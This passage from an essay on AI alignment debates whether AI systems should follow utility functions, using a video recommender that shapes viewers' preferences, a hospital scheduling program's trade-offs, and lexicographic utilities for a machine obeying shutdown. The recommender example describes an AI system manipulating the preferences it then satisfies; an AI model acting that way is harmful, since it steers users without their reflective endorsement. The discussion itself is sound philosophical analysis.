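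Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that preferences aren't a fixed target, because people form them partly through the technology they use. If a program recommends the same kind of video all weekend, a casual viewer may become a devoted fan, and the program will have satisfied preferences that it helped create. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to support changes that a person endorses on reflection, and to limit manipulation. This seems right, but it requires a standard for distinguishing good changes from bad ones, and the person's preferences at any one moment can't provide that standard.

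Defenders of utility functions can reply that any system that acts has to trade goods off, whatever we call those goods. Suppose the norms of a program that books hospital appointments tell it to keep waits short and to let patients see their own doctors. It makes one patient wait an extra 20 days to see her own doctor, but refuses to let another wait an extra 5 days to see his. If it had done the opposite, just as many patients would have seen their own doctors, with 15 fewer days of waiting. Unless the patients differ in some relevant way, the program should trade waiting time against seeing the same doctor at a consistent rate.

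This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the rate should come from adding up the patients' preferences, since the hospital and its patients could agree on one. It also doesn't show that there must be a single exact rate. The program could treat anything between 5 and 15 days as acceptable, as long as it didn't make pairs of decisions like the one above.

The critics might also say that some goods should never be traded for others. Benavoli and colleagues propose utilities of this kind for a machine that must obey an instruction to shut down. The machine considers its other tasks only when its options are equally obedient. This violates continuity, as does refusing to accept any chance of death for a candy bar. But strict priority is hard to apply when nothing is certain. If a program gave patients' privacy strict priority over their treatment, it would never send a record to a surgeon,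 because there is always some tiny chance that the wrong person will read it. To be useful, the program has to ignore risks below some threshold, and its designers trade privacy against treatment when they choose that threshold.
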